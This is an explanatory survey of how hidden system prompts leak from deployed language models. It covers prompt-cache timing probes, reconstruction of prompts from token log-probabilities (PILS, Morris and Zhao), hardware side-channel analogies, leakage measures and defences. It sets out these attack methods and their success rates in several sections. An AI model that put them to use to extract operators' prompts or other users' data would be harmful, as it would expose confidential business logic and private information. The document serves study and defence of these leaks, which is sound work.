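# Side-channel leakage of system prompts and hidden instructions from deployed language models

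## System prompts, what operators hide in them, and what counts as a side channel

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes a reply by repeating this calculation. Most people use these models through somebody else's product, such as a shop's chat window or a coding assistant. The company or developer that deploys the model in the product is called the operator. It steers the model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user.

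Operators have commercial reasons to keep system prompts hidden. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likens the system prompt to the core logic of a conventional program, which the model executes as a general-purpose engine. Whoever obtains the prompt can clone much of the product. Many applications reveal the prompt to anyone who asks in the right way, but hidden text can also leak without the model reciting it. A computation takes time, occupies memory and sends packets of a certain size, and when such a by-product depends on secret data, it forms a side channel. The idea comes from cryptography, where, according to *Whisper Leak* (2025), attackers have long worked out secret keys from hardware's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing.

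### One stream of tokens

Software joins everything a model receives into one sequence of tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For OpenAI's models, which many operators rent, the company's developer documentation puts hidden instructions from OpenAI first, then tool definitions, then the operator's instructions, then the conversation. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a web search, and its definition describes what the program does and the syntax for calling it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order for its Claude models as tools, system prompt, and messages.

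Many operators also add documents to the prompt. Their software computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, for every document in a collection. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the documents with the closest embeddings, and copies their text into the prompt. An internal manual or a customer's order history can enter the prompt this way without the user seeing it.

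Each message carries a label for its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI and outrank "developer" messages, which come from the operator and outrank the user's. Tool output has no authority of its own. Most of the literature calls the operator's message a system prompt, but OpenAI calls it a developer message. This is the ranking in the October 2025 edition; OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganised one a year later. According to the 2025 edition, users may be unaware of any system or developer messages, and developers may be unaware of the existence or contents of OpenAI's system messages.

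*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the labels on messages as conventions, because the model processes all messages as one stream of tokens and only training gives some of them priority. The user's words and the operator's hidden words pass through the same calculation, so any number the model computes after the system prompt can depend on that prompt. Anything that follows from that number can also depend on it, including things an outsider can measure.

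### What operators hide

The best evidence of what hidden prompts contain comes from prompts that have leaked. Yang and colleagues examined the prompts they obtained from 1,064 applications on six commercial platforms. All of them contained functional logic, meaning the task description and operating rules. Smaller shares contained workflow details such as the names and parameters of tools (5.1%), material from private documents (4.7%), or developers' personal data, including home addresses (2.9%). Credentials appeared in 1.6%. The developer of one popular travel planner had written the access key for a mapping service directly into the prompt. A further 0.8% contained the operator's or platform's own rules for resisting manipulation, which would help an attacker plan around them. These percentages cover only prompts that leaked, and operators who guard their prompts better may also put different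 things in them.

To judge side channels, it helps to sort this material by what an outsider must learn before a leak does harm. The examples in the table come from an invented furniture shop's chat assistant.

| Operator secret | Example | How exact a leak must be |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the prompt | Nine hundred words of instructions that the shop's developer wrote and tuned | Nearly word for word |
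| General rules and guardrail policy (limits on what the model may do or discuss) | A ceiling of 15 per cent on discounts | A paraphrase is enough |
| The fact that a known text is in use | The shop runs on a template that a consultancy sells | One yes or no |
| Retrieved or customer data | A delivery address, copied in to answer a question about an order | One detail may be enough |
| Credentials | The key that opens the warehouse database | Every character |

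The right-hand column matters for reading the research because a method that recovers only the gist of a prompt exposes the discount rule but not the database key. Rules exist to change what the model does, so a rule that never showed in any reply would have no purpose. The model seldom needs to know a credential at all. In guidance that Serpa and colleagues quote, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, tells developers not to count on the prompt staying hidden or rely on it to enforce security.

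### How a reply is made, and what shows at each step

A model begins a reply with the prefill stage, in which it processes the entire prompt in parallel. For every token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses in later steps. Longer prompts take longer to prefill. An outsider cannot observe prefill directly but can tell when it ends, because the first piece of the reply then appears. The delay between sending a request and receiving that piece is the time to first token. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) points out that this delay mostly reflects queueing plus prefill, so a slow start may mean a long hidden prompt or a busy server.

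By the end of the stream, the model has formed a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Whoever runs the machines can see it, but outsiders ordinarily cannot.

The model next turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, write this as ℓ = Wh, where h is the hidden state, W is a fixed table of numbers belonging to the model, and the entries of ℓ are the scores, or logits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, they give a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and a hidden state of roughly 4,600 numbers. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to one:

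p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / (exp(ℓ_1) + exp(ℓ_2) + … + exp(ℓ_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm of p_i is the logprob of token i.

These numbers can reveal a hidden instruction even when the words don't. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "perhaps" and "no", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the operator adds a rule that makes the assistant a little more cautious, and the logit of "perhaps" rises to 1.5, the probabilities become 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If the software always picks the most likely token, the customer reads "yes" in both cases, but someone who could see the logprobs would see the one for "yes" drop from −0.41 to −0.55.

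Some interfaces return these values. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, describes a request that returned the logprob of each token in the reply and up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for a newer interface, still lists logprobs among the data a caller can request. The caller is normally the operator's software, so a customer in a chat window sees none of this data unless the operator passes it on.

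The software then chooses a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. Anyone who reads the reply can see the choice. A single token reveals little about the probabilities behind it, but when tokens are drawn at random, a reader can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Readers can also see which requests the model tends to answer and which it refuses.

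In the decode stage, the model adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one. Services commonly stream the reply, sending pieces as soon as they exist, which also exposes the timing of the calculation. Yan and Zhang express the total waiting time for a reply of N tokens as the time to first token plus the sum of the N − 1 gaps between tokens. Those gaps can depend on content. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, describes a common speed-up called speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one step. The reply arrives faster when the large model accepts more of the draft, so predictable text tends to arrive faster than surprising text. Encryption hides the words on their way to the user, but the sizes of the packets and the intervals between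 them remain visible.

### The prefix cache

Prefill takes a lot of computation, and much of it is repeated. A shop's assistant may receive ten thousand questions a day, each preceded by the same system prompt. Providers therefore save the keys and values for the opening part of a prompt in a prefix cache and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. A request that can reuse stored work is a cache hit, and one that cannot is a cache miss. If the shop's system prompt is 3,000 tokens long and the question is 50, the model only has to process the last 50 tokens on a hit, so the reply starts sooner.

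Cached tokens can be reused only if the new prompt matches the cached one from the first token. Yan and Zhang explain that each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the top makes everything stored after it unusable. System prompts suit this kind of reuse because they come near the front and stay the same from user to user. OpenAI also discounts reused tokens by up to 95%, so operators have good reason to keep their hidden text stable and cached.

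The time saved by caching creates a leak, because someone who sends a prompt with a guessed opening and gets an unusually fast start learns that matching text was probably in the cache. OpenAI's documentation calls this "cache-hit probing" and suggests a separate cache key for each of an operator's customers to help prevent it, one of several remedies with counterparts in hardware security. The timing signal is limited because c
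ached entries expire, by default after five minutes without use at Anthropic and after a minimum of thirty on OpenAI's newer models, and because OpenAI does not promise that every eligible request will start faster. Timing is not always necessary, though, since both companies report to the caller how many tokens came from the cache, so anyone with direct API access can see a hit.

### Direct disclosure and side channels

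Direct disclosure happens when someone persuades the model to state its hidden text in a reply, as when a customer of the furniture shop talks the assistant into typing out "offer at most 15 per cent off". Serpa and colleagues tested for it by putting a random sixteen-character code in the system prompt and counting a success only when that exact code appeared in a reply.

Suppose a shop's assistant never mentions its rules, but the shop's software sends every question about refunds through an additional check that takes half a second. A customer who notices the delay learns through a side channel, the duration of the reply, that refunds get special treatment.

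The boundary is less clear than these two cases suggest. *Beyond Data Privacy* defines side-channel attacks as exploiting indirect leakage through system behaviours "such as timing, memory usage, and input/output patterns", and groups the known attacks on chatbots by whether they exploit generation time, cache timing or packet sizes. Logprobs fit awkwardly because providers return them on purpose, but they still count as a side channel when an observer uses them to infer a system prompt that nobody meant to publish. Refusals are a mixed case, because a model that refuses to reveal a secret can still leak information about it if its refusals vary with how close a guess is. Serpa and colleagues report this kind of behaviour in one model, MiMo v2.6 Pro, and also call it a side channel.

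### Confirming a text and recovering one

Studies of leakage report success at two different tasks. In membership inference, the observer already has a candidate text and wants to know whether it was used. For example, a consultancy that sells prompt templates may want to check whether a furniture shop is using one without paying for it. In reconstruction, the observer doesn't have the text and tries to produce it. A rival shop that has never seen the instructions has reconstructed the prompt if it produces a text that reads much like them. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris and Zhao, 2023) formalised reconstruction from next-token probabilities, and "inversion" has become the usual name for rebuilding an input from a model's outputs or internal numbers.

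Membership inference, which tests whether a given prefix is in the cache, can be harmful. *Isonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence for shared caches, treats this test as the basis of all cache side-channel attacks, including prompt extraction, and counts its result as a leak even when the observer already knows the text. An observer who tests many short continuations can use the yes-or-no results to reconstruct a prompt.

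The number of timing tests an observer needs depends on the secret. A random, case-sensitive code of sixteen letters and digits has 62^16 possible values, or about 95 bits of information, while Yan and Zhang put the yield of one timing test at a few bits at most. Much also depends on whether the observer can confirm part of the text separately from the rest. On OpenAI's newer models, the cache stores a prefix only if it has at least 1,024 tokens, and the service looks for matches only at certain boundaries, such as the ends of messages. This presumably makes it much harder to guess the text piece by piece, but it does little to protect the furniture shop from the consultancy, which already has the whole template.

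### Four observers

What leaks depends on where the observer stands, and four positions recur in the research.

An ordinary user has only the product's public interface. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the system prompt nor the model's internals, but who can send unlimited queries and read all the replies. Such an attacker can also time the replies. Laboratory studies often give the attacker logprobs as well, and results obtained with them apply to ordinary users only if the product exposes logprobs.

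Another tenant is a different customer whose requests run on the same machines. Yan and Zhang model this tenant as an ordinary client who can open several accounts, choose prompts freely and record the timing of every piece of the reply, but who cannot read other people's prompts or inspect the cache. Whether the tenant can learn anything from the cache depends on who shares it. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that different organisations never share a cache. That keeps the rival shop out of the furniture shop's cache, at least by design, but the furniture shop's own customers all use the shop's account and may share a cache with each other unless the shop separates them.

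A network eavesdropper, such as someone on the user's wireless network or at an internet provider, sees the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets without sending prompts or reading replies. The attack in *Whisper Leak* uses the sequence of sizes and times to classify the topic of the user's prompt, so it exposes the user's information more than the operator's.

The last observer has access to internal data, as an employee of the hosting company or a thief with a copy of the operator's embedding database would. This observer can reach hidden states, stored embeddings, memory contents and log files, and many of the limits on outsiders no longer apply. Ordinary customers have similar access when an operator ships the model and its system prompt inside an application that runs on their computers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines models that run on consumers' own computers,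 and its tests cover whether the text of a prompt stays in memory after the reply and whether the surrounding application keeps it in files.

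## Attacker models and countermeasures taken from hardware security

Most methods for studying these leaks come from attacks on encryption software. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed how to work out a secret key from the time a computer takes to use it. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two common cryptographic methods, raise a known number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the secret one binary digit at a time and performs an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. The time this multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved, so an observer who already has the earlier digits can predict it. To find the next digit, the observer collects total times for many inputs, assumes the digit is 1, and subtracts the predicted time of the extra multiplication from each total. The remaining times vary less than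 the totals if the assumption is right, and more if it is wrong.

On a 120 MHz Pentium, Kocher's full calculation took about 420 ms, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 ms. Even so, with 250 timings, comparing predicted and measured times favoured the correct guess 88.5% of the time. The attacker can reuse these timings for every later digit, and a wrong guess soon shows because later predictions stop matching. The number of timings needed therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the key, while the number of possible keys doubles with every digit.

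*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (David Brumley and Dan Boneh, 2003) showed that an attacker can exploit small timing differences over a network, which many engineers had believed a busy server would hide. The attack extracted a 1,024-bit RSA key from a web server about half a mile away, across three routers of a campus network. The server used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, whose decryption time depended on whether a submitted number was just above or just below a secret factor of the key. Each comparison halved the range in which the factor could lie. A typical attack took 1.4 million queries and about two hours, with repeated sampling to remove the network's noise. Adding six instructions that do nothing could reverse the direction of the timing difference for one digit, so a test that finds no leak in one build of a program is weak evidence that the next build is safe.

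### Leaks through shared processors

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) reports that a read takes about 0.3 nanoseconds from the fastest cache and 50 to 150 from main memory. Programs on the same processor share the cache, so one program's reads push out another's data. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, usually uses lookup tables, and in its first round it combines a byte of the message with a byte of the key to get each position it looks up. *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (Bernstein, 2004) warns that it is very hard to write software that reads a table in the same time whatever the position.

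Tromer and colleagues filled the cache with their own data, let the cipher run, and timed how long their data took to read back. Slow reads showed which parts of its lookup tables the cipher had used, which narrowed down the key. Against Linux disk encryption, they recovered the whole key with 800 writes, 65 ms of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Although the operating system stopped them from reading the cipher's data, they could still learn where in the cache it lay.

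Two attacks published in 2018, Meltdown and Spectre, used the cache to read arbitrary memory. To save time, processors carry out instructions before it is certain that the program needs them, and discard the results if it does not. The discarded work still leaves data in the cache, which makes this practice less safe than designers had assumed. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz et al., 2018) demonstrated the effect with a program that used the number 84 to select one of 256 blocks of memory. The program never officially reached the instruction that read the block, but afterwards only block 84 loaded quickly. An ordinary program could use this technique to read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, at up to 503 kilobytes per second. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin et al., 2018) describes an attack that instead makes the victim's own program run ahead past a safety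 check and leave traces of its secrets in the cache.

### Stating and measuring a leak

To compare such different attacks, a researcher has to state what the observer sees, what the secret is, how many observations the observer may make, and how to measure leakage. The table lists these for the 2003 attack and for an invented case in which the furniture shop's provider shares one prompt cache among its tenants.

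| | Web server attack of 2003 | Another tenant tests the shop's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Time from each query to its reply | Time to first token |
| Secret | A factor of the server's key | Whether the shop uses a known template |
| Observations | About 1.4 million | As many as the tenant's rate limit allows |
| Measure of leakage | Recovery of the key | Advantage |

The type of measurement an observer can make can matter far more than how long they spend measuring. Tromer and colleagues ran Bernstein's attack, which times whole encryptions, against the same disk encryption and found no signal in ten hours.

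The strictest standard is noninterference. In the definition given by SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Computers that serve many people behave partly at random, so the definition has to concern probabilities. Let V be everything the observer sees within the permitted observations. Noninterference requires that

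Pr(V = v | secret s) = Pr(V = v | secret s′)

for every possible view v and every pair of secrets s and s′. A system that satisfies this leaks nothing about the secret, however clever the observer's analysis.

Most real systems fall short, and advantage measures by how much:

advantage = Pr("yes" | secret present) − Pr("yes" | secret absent)

An observer who answers "yes" 90% of the time when the shop uses the template, and 20% of the time when it does not, has an advantage of 0.7. An observer who always answers "yes" never misses a template but has an advantage of zero. The best achievable advantage equals the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is half the sum, over all views, of the absolute difference between a view's probabilities in the two cases. The distance is zero exactly when noninterference holds for that pair of cases.

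Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, apply this measure to shared prompt caches. They compare the case where the victim sends a certain text with the case where the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else uses, and they count one test per secret. They also prove a bound that separates leakage from what the observer could have guessed anyway. If the observer's views under any two equally long candidate texts differ by at most T in total variation, and the most likely candidate had probability m beforehand, the observer names the right text with probability at most m + (1 − m)T. For example, if a rival is already 60% sure which template the shop uses, a leak with T = 0.1 can raise the rival's chance of being right to at most 64%.

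### Independence and separation

Countermeasures fall into five groups: making the computation independent of the secret, separating the parties, adding noise or padding, limiting or detecting observation, and keeping the secret out of the system.

Cryptographers call code constant-time if the secret never determines which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads. Billy Bob Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed two decades of such rules and found that attackers had eventually exploited every relaxation of them. Intel, for instance, allowed secret-dependent reads within a single cache line because it assumed they all took equally long, but the CacheBleed attack recovered an RSA key from small differences in their timing. Compilers can also introduce leaks, as when a 2015 Microsoft compiler inserted a secret-dependent branch into a program written to have none. In experiments,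 Brumley also found a leak in how OpenSSL and Google's BoringSSL load private keys, which happens outside the cipher code that the rules usually cover.

Code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets is often slow. Tromer and colleagues estimated that AES without lookup tables runs more than ten times slower, though versions that encrypt many blocks in parallel can match the speed of ordinary ones. RSA has a faster remedy called blinding. The server multiplies each incoming message by a fresh random number before decrypting it and removes the effect afterwards, so an observer no longer knows which numbers the server is processing with the secret key. Brumley and Boneh cite a slowdown of 2–10%, and blinding defeated their attack.

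Separation stops the parties from sharing the resource that leaks. The main remedy for Meltdown removed the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that the kernel's memory had been there for speed, and that the processor now has to switch memory maps on every call to the kernel and every return. The separation was also incomplete, because a later attack, Foreshadow, could reach memory outside the program's map, according to *Fallout* (2019).

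Full separation would require the machine to clear several internal buffers very often and halt neighbouring processor cores. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, called the overhead "unacceptable". Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that manufacturers' hardware fixes cut overhead tenfold for programs that call the operating system heavily, but hardly changed it for JavaScript applications. In prompt caches, a cache salt separates tenants by preventing them from reusing each other's cached entries.

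### Noise, padding and limits on observation

Noise looks like a cheap remedy, and a small calculation shows its weakness. Suppose a cache hit saves 10 ms and the server's ordinary delays have a standard deviation of 50 ms. An observer who knows the average delay for hits and for misses, and answers "hit" whenever a reply starts earlier than the midpoint between them, gets an advantage of only 0.08 from one timing. The average of 100 independent timings has a standard deviation of 50/√100, or 5 ms. The difference is now twice the noise, and the advantage rises to 0.68. With 400 timings it reaches 0.95. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, a time difference Δ and n timings,

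advantage = 2Φ(Δ√n / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An operator who makes the noise ten times larger forces the observer to collect a hundred times as many timings, but the channel stays open. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings against 10 ms of variation needs about ten million after the defender adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second. Those delays would have to average several seconds, and Kocher still did not consider the protection adequate.

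Averaging repeated timings removes less noise if they aren't independent, and timings taken in quick succession may reflect the same queue. The observer's own request can also put the tested text into the cache, which spoils the next measurement. Repetition still helps in practice. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studied software that reuses stored answers for questions with similar meanings. Using five trials instead of one raised the accuracy of telling cache hits from misses from 81.4% to 95.4%.

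Padding, which makes every operation appear to take equally long, can close a timing channel. Random delay cannot. But padding works only if every operation takes as long as the slowest one. Tromer and colleagues point out that every AES encryption would then be as slow as one that finds nothing in the cache. Padding would also not stop their main attack, which timed reads of the attacker's own memory rather than the encryption. Delay schemes for language models and padding of network packets involve the same tradeoff between speed and coverage.

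Limiting observations works best against attacks that need many samples. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would make the 2003 attack take almost four years, but it would still allow the 800 writes that exposed the disk key in a single day. Operating systems can also make clocks less precise, but attackers can average over more samples, and a sufficiently coarse clock disrupts legitimate programs. Detection is difficult when innocent traffic looks like an attack. Sun and Xiao argue that if an attacker imitates honest tenants who send large batches of documents, a provider that judges by traffic alone cannot block the attacker without blocking those tenants equally often.

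Keeping the secret out of the exposed system is often simpler. Kocher's attack fails if the computer picks a new secret exponent for each operation. Servers that handed decryption to dedicated hardware, most of which had its own defences, escaped Brumley and Boneh's 2003 attack. Moving a key elsewhere is not enough if outsiders can still make the system use it and time the result. Brumley and Boneh extracted a key from one virtual machine, a software-simulated computer, because another on the same hardware could send it messages to decrypt.

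### A key and a prompt

Much of the attacker model from processor cache research also applies to language models. Song and colleagues describe a tenant with ordinary access who first learns how cache hits and misses affect timing, then uses the difference to infer what others sent. The timing difference can be larger than in processors. A processor cache shortens a read by some 100 nanoseconds, while on an idle server tested by Sun and Xiao, a hit on 1,024 tokens let the requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. A system prompt may also stay unchanged for months, which gives observers time to average repeated measurements.

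A system prompt is much longer than an AES key but much easier to guess. The key commonly has 128 random bits, so an observer who could only test complete guesses would need about 2^127 attempts on average. If the furniture shop's discount ceiling is a whole number from 1 to 50 per cent, it holds less than six bits of information, so a leak too slow to threaten the key can still expose a business rule like this one.

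A key is also useful only if it is exactly right, though an observer doesn't have to measure all of it. Once Brumley and Boneh had the first half of the secret factor's digits, a known algorithm could calculate the rest. A prompt has no mathematical structure that allows this, but a paraphrase can be enough for a competitor. Studies that count only exact recovery therefore understate the harm to operators.

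The largest difference from cryptography is that a system prompt is supposed to change the model's output. Cryptographers design ciphers so that their output reveals nothing useful about the key, and noninterference is a sensible goal for everything else an observer can measure. Full noninterference between a system prompt and the replies would make the prompt useless. Blinding also has no obvious equivalent for prompts, because it relies on arithmetic that lets the server remove a random number at the end of the computation.

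An operator can require that response times, cache behaviour and packet sizes not depend on the system prompt. The content of the replies has to depend on it, so Sun and Xiao exclude leaks through that content from their definition. An operator can also require that replies not depend on a secret they don't need, such as a shop's database key, which the shop can store on its own server and leave out of the prompt.

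## Laboratory experiments on token probabilities

The content of a reply has to depend on the system prompt. Logprobs depend on it in much finer detail, so a hidden instruction can change them even when the wording of the reply stays the same.

To measure how far such traces reach, Morris and Zhao replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the swap at growing distances from the changed word. The effect can fade to nothing when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives most weight to the likeliest tokens. It persisted when they stored each probability as 16 binary digits and counted the digits that differed, which gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. A word can therefore still affect the probabilities of very unlikely tokens after it has stopped affecting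 what the model is likely to write next.

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant about delivery times. The rule about discounts may leave the reply unchanged but raise the probability that the next word is "discount" from one in a million to two in a million. An observer with access to the whole distribution could see this increase.

### Ratios that return the hidden state

A list of 100,277 logprobs looks like a great deal of data, but most of it is redundant, because the model calculates all of it from a few thousand numbers. The logits are ℓ = Wh, so the logit of token i is w_i · h, where w_i is the token's row in the table W and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Softmax then gives the logprob:

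log p_i = w_i · h − log(exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_V))

The last term depends on h in a complicated way, but it is the same for every token. Subtracting the logprob of one fixed token, here the last in the vocabulary, removes it:

log(p_i / p_V) = (w_i − w_V) · h

The logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is therefore a linear function of the hidden state, meaning a weighted sum of its entries with fixed weights. Nazir and colleagues build their method on this result. If the hidden state has D numbers, D log-ratios give D linear equations in D unknowns. As long as no equation follows from the others, the ratios determine the hidden state and all the remaining logprobs.

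A model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (2, 1), shows this in full.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Log-ratio to "elm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | −1.44 | 2 |
| pine | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | −2.44 | 1 |
| ash | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.64 | −0.44 | 3 |
| elm | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 | −3.44 | 0 |

The log-ratios for "oak" and "pine" are 2 and 1, which are the two entries of the hidden state. The log-ratio for "ash" is 3, the sum of the other two, so it adds no information. An observer who knew only the log-ratio for "oak" would know that the first entry of the hidden state is 2 but would not know the second.

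Real weight rows are less simple, and an outsider usually doesn't know them. The ratios then give the hidden state multiplied by an unknown but fixed matrix. A neural network can learn to work with this product if it is trained on enough examples from the same model. The choice of tokens also matters. If "oak" and "pine" had the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), their ratios would be 2 and 4, and neither would reveal the second number in the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues therefore used slightly more tokens than the theorem requires and picked them at random.

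The theorem is about how much of the hidden state the logprobs preserve. It does not show that the hidden state preserves the prompt, a separate question that researchers have also studied with direct access to hidden states. The theorem reduces the number of logprobs an observer of GPT-3.5 Turbo needs at each step from 100,277 to about 4,600, so 21 steps of a reply now require fewer logprobs than one step did before.

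### Rebuilding user prompts

In the first experiments, Morris and Zhao trained an inverter, a second language model that guesses the prompt from the next-token probabilities at a single step. The inverter had 222 million parameters and was trained on 2.33 million instructions, with a limit of 64 tokens. The target was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. On instructions held back from training, the inverter recovered 26.6% word for word from the base model, which only continues text, and 23.4% from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow safety rules.

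They also tried 20 ways of asking the target for its prompt outright. None produced an exact copy from Llama 2 Chat, but the best one succeeded 36.5% of the time on the base model, more often than the inverter did. An attacker doesn't need a side channel if the model repeats its input on request, so logprobs matter for models whose training makes them withhold the prompt.

Nazir and colleagues call their method PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences". It feeds the inverter the compressed logprobs from many successive steps of the reply, because a model may not touch on some part of the prompt until it has written several words. In one example, the hidden word "afraid" became recoverable when the reply reached "fear". In a less obvious case, a reply containing "have" revealed "felt". Training an inverter took about a week on four graphics processors.

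The table shows the percentage of user prompts that each method recovered exactly. The general instructions resemble the ones the inverters trained on. The coding and chat requests come from separate collections. Anthropic gathered the chat requests, many of which are about harmful subjects, to train assistants to be helpful and harmless.

| Target model and method | General instructions | Coding requests | Chat requests |
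|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, logprobs from one step (2023) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, text of replies only (2024) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, PILS (2025) | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, PILS (2025) | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

The rise from 23% to 51% comes almost entirely from the extra steps. When Nazir and colleagues limited PILS to one step, it recovered 24.3% of general instructions, about the same as the older method. With 16 steps it recovered 40.5%, and an inverter trained on 32 steps and given 64 recovered 51.1%. Compression adds little accuracy by itself, but it makes long sequences of logprobs practical to collect and store.

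Nazir and colleagues were surprised to find that an inverter also improved when it received more steps than it had trained on. On coding requests, an inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of prompts when given 16 steps and 56.7% when given 32. Limiting the length of replies would therefore reduce the leak, but few products would be useful if their replies were limited to a dozen words.

Nazir and colleagues suggest that the lower figures for Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model from Meta, may reflect its more thorough safety training. Inversion still recovered almost a third of the general instructions, and they advise against relying on such training, or on the cost of running the attack, to protect a sensitive prompt. The experiments don't show how well the method would work on the much larger models that companies sell today. Morris and Zhao found that the target's size made hardly any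 difference across versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but the largest version is tiny by current standards.

### System messages

Operators care more about whether an outsider can recover their instructions than whether the outsider can recover a customer's question. Nazir and colleagues tested the recovery of instructions on two public collections of system prompts, one of roles for ChatGPT to play and the other of instructions for custom assistants from OpenAI's GPT Store. The results were much worse than for customers' questions.

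Exact match counts a recovery only if the whole text is right. Token F1 gives credit for shared tokens regardless of their order. Precision is the share of the guessed tokens that appear in the true prompt, recall is the share of the true prompt's tokens that appear in the guess, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the furniture shop's rule is "Offer at most 15 per cent off sofas" and an inverter returns "Offer at most 50 per cent off sofas". Counting words as tokens, seven of eight match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 87.5%, but the discount limit, the one fact a rival wanted, is wrong. If the inverter instead returns "Never give discounts above 15 per cent", only three words match and F1 falls to 40%, but the rival now knows the limit. F1 can therefore be a misleading measure of whether a secret has leaked.

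Partial overlap also doesn't mean that recovery is nearly complete, because instructions share many ordinary words and a guess on the right subject will contain many of them. Morris and Zhao trained one inverter only on the text of replies, and it scored an F1 of 65.1 on Llama 2 Chat's prompts but recovered none of them exactly. The same inverter scored 90% on another common measure, the similarity of the two texts' embeddings. Nazir and colleagues dropped that measure because nearly every method scores high on it.

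Results for system messages are reported as token F1 and BLEU, a score that rewards runs of consecutive words in the right order. The F1 scores for Llama 2 Chat were as follows.

| Method | ChatGPT roles | GPT Store assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Text of replies only | 25.3 | 32.2 |
| PILS, without tuning | 38.3 | 34.1 |
| PILS, tuned on 50 prompts from the same collection | 50.7 | 43.7 |

On users' general instructions, PILS had reached an F1 of 88.9 and a BLEU of 79.4. Before tuning, BLEU fell even more sharply than F1, to 7.7 on the ChatGPT roles and 10.8 on the GPT Store assistants. PILS found many of the right words but seldom reproduced a phrase. On the GPT Store prompts, its lead over the text-only method in F1 was smaller than the statistical error. In BLEU it led by 10.8 to 6.3, about twice the error, which is weak evidence that logprobs helped there without tuning. The test sets were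 small, because setting aside 50 prompts from each collection for tuning left only 103 ChatGPT roles and 29 GPT Store assistants.

Nazir and colleagues think system messages are harder to recover because training discourages models from revealing them. That is probably part of the explanation, but tuning the inverter on just 50 examples raised F1 by about 12 points on one collection and 10 on the other. The target model had not changed, so some of the difficulty must have come from the inverter's unfamiliarity with how people write system prompts. Length may matter as well, since an inverter trained on short instructions has little practice at producing several hundred words. An attacker with a large collection of system prompts could reduce both problems, and Nazir and colleagues expect such a collection to improve results greatly. Today's low scores partly reflect how the inverter was trained,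 so operators can't assume they will stay low.

At an F1 of 44 to 51, a rival would probably learn the purpose of the furniture shop's assistant and some of its vocabulary, but would not recover all nine hundred carefully tuned words. Names and other specific details appear especially hard to recover. When reconstructing a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, Morris and Zhao's inverter produced one of almost the same form about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A database key contains no familiar wording to help an inverter reconstruct it, so an exact copy seems even less likely.

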